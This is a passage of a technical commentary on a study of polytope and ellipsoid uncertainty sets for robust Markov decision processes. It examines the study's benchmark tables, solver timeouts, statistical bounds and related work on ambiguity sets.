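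Suppose the data show that $u_1$ lies in $[0.6,0.8]$, $u_2$ in $[0.4,0.6]$ and their average in $[0.58,0.62]$. At a position that the rover has never visited, the success probability is $0.75u_1+0.25u_2$. Without the shared parameters, we would know only that it lies between 0 and 1. The two linear programs give $[0.59,0.71]$, with the extremes at $(u_1,u_2)=(0.6,0.56)$ and $(0.8,0.44)$. The box around the region ignores the limit on the average and gives $[0.55,0.75]$.

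For the polytope, the resulting uncertainty sets satisfy

$$\mathcal P_{U}\subseteq\mathcal P_{\text{pair}}\subseteq\mathcal P_{\text{expression}}\subseteq\mathcal P_{\text{interval}},\qquad \mathcal P_{\text{expression}}\subseteq\mathcal P_{\text{parameter}},$$

where $\mathcal P_{\text{interval}}$ uses the original pooled intervals. The per-parameter set can be better or worse than these intervals. In the example, it widens the average from $[0.58,0.62]$ to $[0.5,0.7]$. But if one action succeeds with probability $u$ and another with probability $1-u$, and both intervals are $[0.4,0.7]$, the shared parameter must lie in $[0.4,0.6]$, so both intervals shrink.

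If an action has only two possible successors, replacing the per-pair set with per-expression intervals loses no accuracy. The probability of one successor determines that of the other, so the permitted distributions form a line segment, which an interval describes exactly. With more successors, intervals can allow combinations of probabilities that no single parameter vector produces.

Schnitzer and colleagues state that the order carries over to ellipsoids. This is true of the three approximations of $E$, but the original intervals need not contain any of them, because the regression doesn't use those intervals.

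Some models multiply parameters together, which makes the constraints nonlinear. McCormick envelopes replace each product $xy$ with a new variable and four linear inequalities that depend on the limits of $x$ and $y$. If both lie in $[0.4,0.6]$, the relaxation lets their product at $x=y=0.5$ take any value from 0.24 to 0.26 instead of 0.25. The largest error is a quarter of the product of the two intervals' widths, so halving both widths cuts the error to a quarter. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore first tighten each variable's limits by solving two linear programs, rebuild the inequalities and repeat.

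### Six benchmarks with the same data

The main experiment drew 100,000 trajectories from each true model under a policy that chose actions uniformly. Every method then received the same data, a required confidence of 0.999 and two hours. The six benchmarks, each in three sizes, were:

- Aircraft, in which an aircraft must avoid another one on a grid.
- Betting Game, in which a player chooses stakes over a fixed number of rounds.
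- Engagement, in which a company tries to lead a customer to a purchase.
- Mars Rover, the navigation problem with two channels.
- Glider, in which an underwater vehicle drifts with ocean currents.
- Parallel Betting, in which one stake applies to two games.

The models had from 357 to about 1.7 million states, 2 to 6 parameters and up to 185,209 expressions. For each uncertainty set, Schnitzer and colleagues computed the worst and best value of the policy that is optimal in the true model, so a narrower range means a tighter set. The next table gives some of these ranges. The values are probabilities of success for Aircraft and Mars Rover and amounts of money for the two betting games, so the lower end is the worst case. For Engagement and Glider, the values are costs and travel times, so the upper end is the worst case.

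| Model | Original intervals | Polytope, per expression | Ellipsoid, per expression | Polytope, per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (50, 10) | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 | 0.710 to 0.780 | 0.725 to 0.761 |
| Aircraft (200, 40) | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 | 0.768 to 0.844 | 0.769 to 0.838 |
| Betting Game (150) | 17.5 to 250 | 54.7 to 63.3 | 53.6 to 66.1 | 54.7 to 63.3 |
| Engagement (100) | 38.4 to 49.3 | 39.8 to 45 | 35.6 to 53.2 | 39.8 to 45 |
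| Mars Rover (75, 75) | 0 to 0.895 | 0.619 to 0.647 | 0.605 to 0.658 | timeout |
| Glider (51, 47) | 89.8 to 22,443 | 100.76 to 101.12 | 100.57 to 101.32 | 100.76 to 101.12 |
| Parallel Betting (10) | 26.4 to 40.6 | 31.1 to 32.9 | 29.3 to 34.9 | 31.1 to 32.8 |

Using the shared parameters usually matters far more than the shape of the region. On Glider, the original intervals allow a worst-case travel time of more than 22,000 steps, probably because random actions rarely reach some cells, which leaves the intervals there very wide. The polytope and the ellipsoid both reduce this to about 101. These figures come from the paper's separate comparison with ellipsoids, where the ranges are nested correctly. The paper's main results for Glider (51, 47) can't all be right, because the original intervals give a range of 62.3 to 20,001 and a smaller set gives 58.8 to 59.1, which should lie inside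 that range.

Engagement is an exception, because the ellipsoid's range there is wider than the original intervals' range at all three sizes. The per-parameter box does even worse. On Engagement (100), its worst-case cost is 5,422 for the polytope and 9,740 for the ellipsoid. The parameters are the shares of five customer types and must sum to one, which a box can't enforce.

On the Betting Game, the per-expression intervals give the same range as the per-pair polytope because every bet has only two outcomes, a win or a loss. On Aircraft, where actions have more outcomes, the intervals are noticeably looser.

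In a second experiment, the program also used the current model to guide data collection. Whenever visits to any state-action pair doubled, it rebuilt the uncertainty set and switched to the policy with the best optimistic value. With the per-pair polytope, it needed up to about ten times fewer trajectories than with the original intervals to reach the same guarantee. This experiment did not include ellipsoids.

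### Is the polytope consistently tighter?

Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the polytope "consistently yields tighter uncertainty sets" than the ellipsoid. With per-expression intervals, both versions finished on 16 models. The polytope gave the narrower range on 15 of them, although the difference on Aircraft (100, 20) was only 0.001. The ellipsoid gave the narrower range on the other, Aircraft (200, 40), with 0.076 against 0.096. It also gave the narrower range on this model when both regions used the per-parameter box.

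The per-pair polytope does slightly better still on Aircraft (200, 40), with a range of 0.069. The per-pair ellipsoid might have done even better, but it exceeded the time limit on every model, so there are no results for it. "Usually" would therefore describe the results better than "consistently".

The running times, in seconds, include building the model and solving it:

| Model | Original intervals | Polytope, per expression | Ellipsoid, per expression | Polytope, per pair |
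|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (50, 10) | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 28.6 |
| Aircraft (200, 40) | 298 | 314 | 2,012 | 2,193 |
| Betting Game (150) | 15.4 | 30.6 | 1,922 | 17.8 |
| Engagement (100) | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Mars Rover (75, 75) | 247 | 257 | 326 | timeout |
| Glider (51, 47) | 11.4 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 5,783 |
| Parallel Betting (10) | 1.5 | 3.6 | 26.1 | 74.2 |

The per-pair polytope timed out on 5 of the 18 models, namely all three Mars Rovers, the largest Glider and the largest Parallel Betting game. Warm starts and vertex lists help, but a vertex list is practical only with few parameters. On Glider (51, 47), building the model took nearly all of the 5,783 seconds, and value iteration took 0.15 seconds.

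The per-expression polytope best balances accuracy and time, as Schnitzer and colleagues also conclude. It failed only on the largest Parallel Betting game, whose 185,209 expressions require 370,418 linear programs. The per-parameter box needs two programs for each of three parameters and finished with a range of 25.4 to 31.7, compared with 13 to 110 for the original intervals.

### Why the cone programs timed out

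Schnitzer and colleagues attribute the timeouts with ellipsoids to the time it takes to solve a second-order cone program for every state-action pair in every backup. A short calculation, not in their paper, suggests that the timeouts may be due more to using a general-purpose solver than to the ellipsoid itself.

For one state-action pair, collect the expressions in $p=c+Bu$ and let $v$ be the next-state values. The inner problem that Schnitzer and colleagues display minimises $(c+Bu)^{\top}v$ over $u\in E$, with no other constraints. This is the regression ellipsoid whose closed form appeared earlier, and the minimum is

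$$(c+B\hat u)^{\top}v-\beta\sqrt{(B^{\top}v)^{\top}M^{-1}(B^{\top}v)} .$$

The inverse of $M$ is the same for all pairs and all backups, so a program needs to compute it only once. Each pair then requires a few dozen multiplications. On Aircraft (200, 40), with about 4.3 million transitions and six parameters, a whole backup requires roughly 60 million multiplications, which take well under a second on an ordinary computer.

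A general solver has a large fixed overhead for each program, however small. At one millisecond per program, even Engagement (100), one of the smaller models, could need six seconds per backup. Two hours would allow about 1,200 backups, which may be too few without discounting. Schnitzer and colleagues do not name their cone solver, so its overhead is unknown.

The same formula gives the per-expression intervals of the ellipsoid without any cone programs:

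$$f(\hat u)\pm\beta\sqrt{b_f^{\top}M^{-1}b_f}.$$

On Betting Game (150), building these intervals took 1,917 seconds for 14,294 cone programs, or about 0.13 seconds for each program with two unknowns. On Betting Game (50), each program took about 0.005 seconds. The ellipsoid is two-dimensional in both models, so its geometry can't explain the more than twentyfold increase. The programs may have had other constraints whose number grows with the model, or the time may have gone into setting up the programs.

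Schnitzer and colleagues require each $p$ in the per-pair set to be a distribution, but the inner problem they display omits this condition. The condition changes the problem because, although the entries of $c+Bu$ always sum to one, some may be negative for some $u$ in the ellipsoid. If the interval formula puts every expression between 0 and 1, no entry can be negative and the closed form is exact.

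Otherwise, the closed form has the same drawbacks as for other ellipsoids that leave the simplex. For actions with two successors, truncating the interval to $[0, 1]$ restores the exact answer. Actions with more successors need a small cone program only when the minimiser of the closed form has a negative entry. Requiring the parameters to stay in the box $D$ would add constraints of the same kind.

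The timeouts therefore show the difficulty of passing millions of tiny optimization problems to a general solver, not that ellipsoids are impractical in value iteration. The per-pair polytope had the same difficulty on the larger models.

### The statistical bound determines the size

The regions $U$ and $E$ differ in both shape and statistical bounds, so comparing them does not separate the two effects. With a single parameter, both regions are intervals, so any difference between them must come from the bounds.

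Suppose a transition has an unknown probability $u$ and the data contain 10,000 trials. At a confidence of 0.999, the binomial interval is about $\pm0.016$ if $u$ is near 0.5 and $\pm0.007$ if $u$ is near 0.05. The regression formula gives $\beta\approx2.73$ and an interval of $\pm0.027$ in both cases. Its noise bound of $\tfrac12$ suits a probability of one half but is far too high for a rare event. However, the regression bound remains valid if earlier outcomes influence which data the program collects next, while an ordinary binomial interval may not.

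The regression gives a narrower interval when many expressions have little data each. Suppose 100 expressions are almost but not exactly equal to $u$, so parameter tying can't pool them. Each has 100 trials with a probability near one half. After dividing $\delta$ among them, each binomial interval is about $\pm0.22$. Their centres differ by chance, so their intersection is narrower, typically about $\pm0.10$. The regression combines all 10,000 trials and gives $\pm0.027$.

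This probably explains the ellipsoid's success on Aircraft (200, 40). The transition probabilities depend on the horizontal position, and each trajectory passes through each position about once. A longer grid therefore has more expressions but about the same number of trials for each. From the smallest model to the largest, the polytope's range widened from 0.06 to 0.12 times the true value, while the ellipsoid's stayed at about 0.09 times.

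Schnitzer and colleagues define the ellipsoid's size using a sum over expressions. If a transition succeeds with probability $u$ and fails with probability $1-u$, this sum counts both outcomes of each trial as separate observations. The second adds no information because the first determines it, but counting it shrinks the interval in the example from $\pm0.027$ to $\pm0.020$. The concentration bound does not cover observations that depend on each other in this way, so the stated guarantee needs a further argument. The ellipsoid may still be large enough in practice, because the bound is loose.

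The bound that sets the ellipsoid's radius is loose. With five parameters and the equivalent of a million trials in every direction, it gives $\beta\approx5.4$, whereas the usual large-sample ellipsoid, based on a chi-squared quantile and the same noise bound, would have a radius of about 2.3. On Engagement (100), the relative width of the range is 0.41 for the ellipsoid and 0.12 for the polytope. If the width shrinks in proportion to the radius, the large-sample ellipsoid would reduce 0.41 to about 0.17. This rough estimate suggests that most of the ellipsoid's disadvantage on this model comes from the bound on its radius rather than its shape.

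The shape of the region also matters. At the same confidence, either a box or a ball can give the smaller worst-case loss, depending on the value vector. For example, suppose the estimates of five parameters have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. At a confidence of 0.999, a box that divides the error probability equally among the parameters extends 3.72 in each direction, and a ball has a radius of 4.53. If the value depends on only one parameter, with a coefficient of 1, the worst-case loss is 3.72 for the box and 4.53 for the ball. If it depends equally on all five, with coefficients of $1/\sqrt5$, the losses are 8.32 for the box and 4.53 for the ball.

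### Do curved sets give better policies?

Ho and colleagues wrote in *Robust ϕ-Divergence MDPs* (2022) that recent statistical studies "point to the superior solution quality offered by nonlinear ambiguity sets". Ambiguity sets are the same as uncertainty sets, and their examples include Kullback-Leibler and Euclidean balls. This seems to contradict the results of Schnitzer and colleagues, but the evidence for the two claims is very different.

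Ho and colleagues support the claim only with Gupta's *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), which concerns optimisation under uncertain distributions in general, not sequential decisions. Gupta compares the size of ambiguity sets with that of the smallest convex set that meets a certain Bayesian guarantee as the amount of data grows. An earlier version, *Near-Optimal Ambiguity sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2015), reports that popular sets based on confidence regions are necessarily much larger than this optimal set. That criticism applies to both curved and flat-sided confidence regions.

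The extra size comes from requiring a confidence region to contain the true parameters, which protects every linear function of them at once. For the five normal parameters, this requires a ball of radius 4.53. If the designer only wants each linear function, considered separately, to have a valid lower bound with probability 0.999, the bound needs to lie 3.09 standard deviations below the estimate. The smallest convex set with these bounds is a ball of radius 3.09. With 50 parameters, the confidence ball grows to a radius of 9.31, while the smaller ball stays at 3.09.

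This argument partly supports curved sets, since the smallest set here is a ball and any polytope with the same guarantee must contain it. But most of the improvement comes from requiring a weaker guarantee, which covers each fixed value vector separately. In a robust Markov decision process, the value vector also depends on the data, so this guarantee doesn't automatically apply to the vector that value iteration produces.

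Russel and Petrik (2018) argue in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* that existing ways of constructing ambiguity sets lead to impractically conservative policies. Their method uses a Bayesian prior to optimise the size and location of each set, and obtains less conservative solutions with the same worst-case guarantee. Both polytopes and ellipsoids can be resized and moved in this way.

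Ho and colleagues also point out that $\phi$-divergence sets, which measure distance through the ratios $p_i/\hat p_i$, have rigorous performance guarantees and are optimal for certain kinds of out-of-sample performance. In 2026, they added that these sets are easy to calibrate to observed transitions. These advantages don't favour curved sets over polytopes, because $\phi$-divergence sets include both the likelihood ellipsoid and the $L_1$ ball, which is a polytope. The 2022 experiments by Ho and colleagues did not compare the quality of policies computed with sets of different shapes.

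Schnitzer and colleagues report direct measurements on sequential problems, but for only two constructions, one with binomial intervals and the other with a conservative regression bound. A test of shape alone would give both regions the same confidence under the same noise model and compare the guarantees. On their benchmarks with linear expressions, the ellipsoid's side of this test would take little computation because of the closed form.
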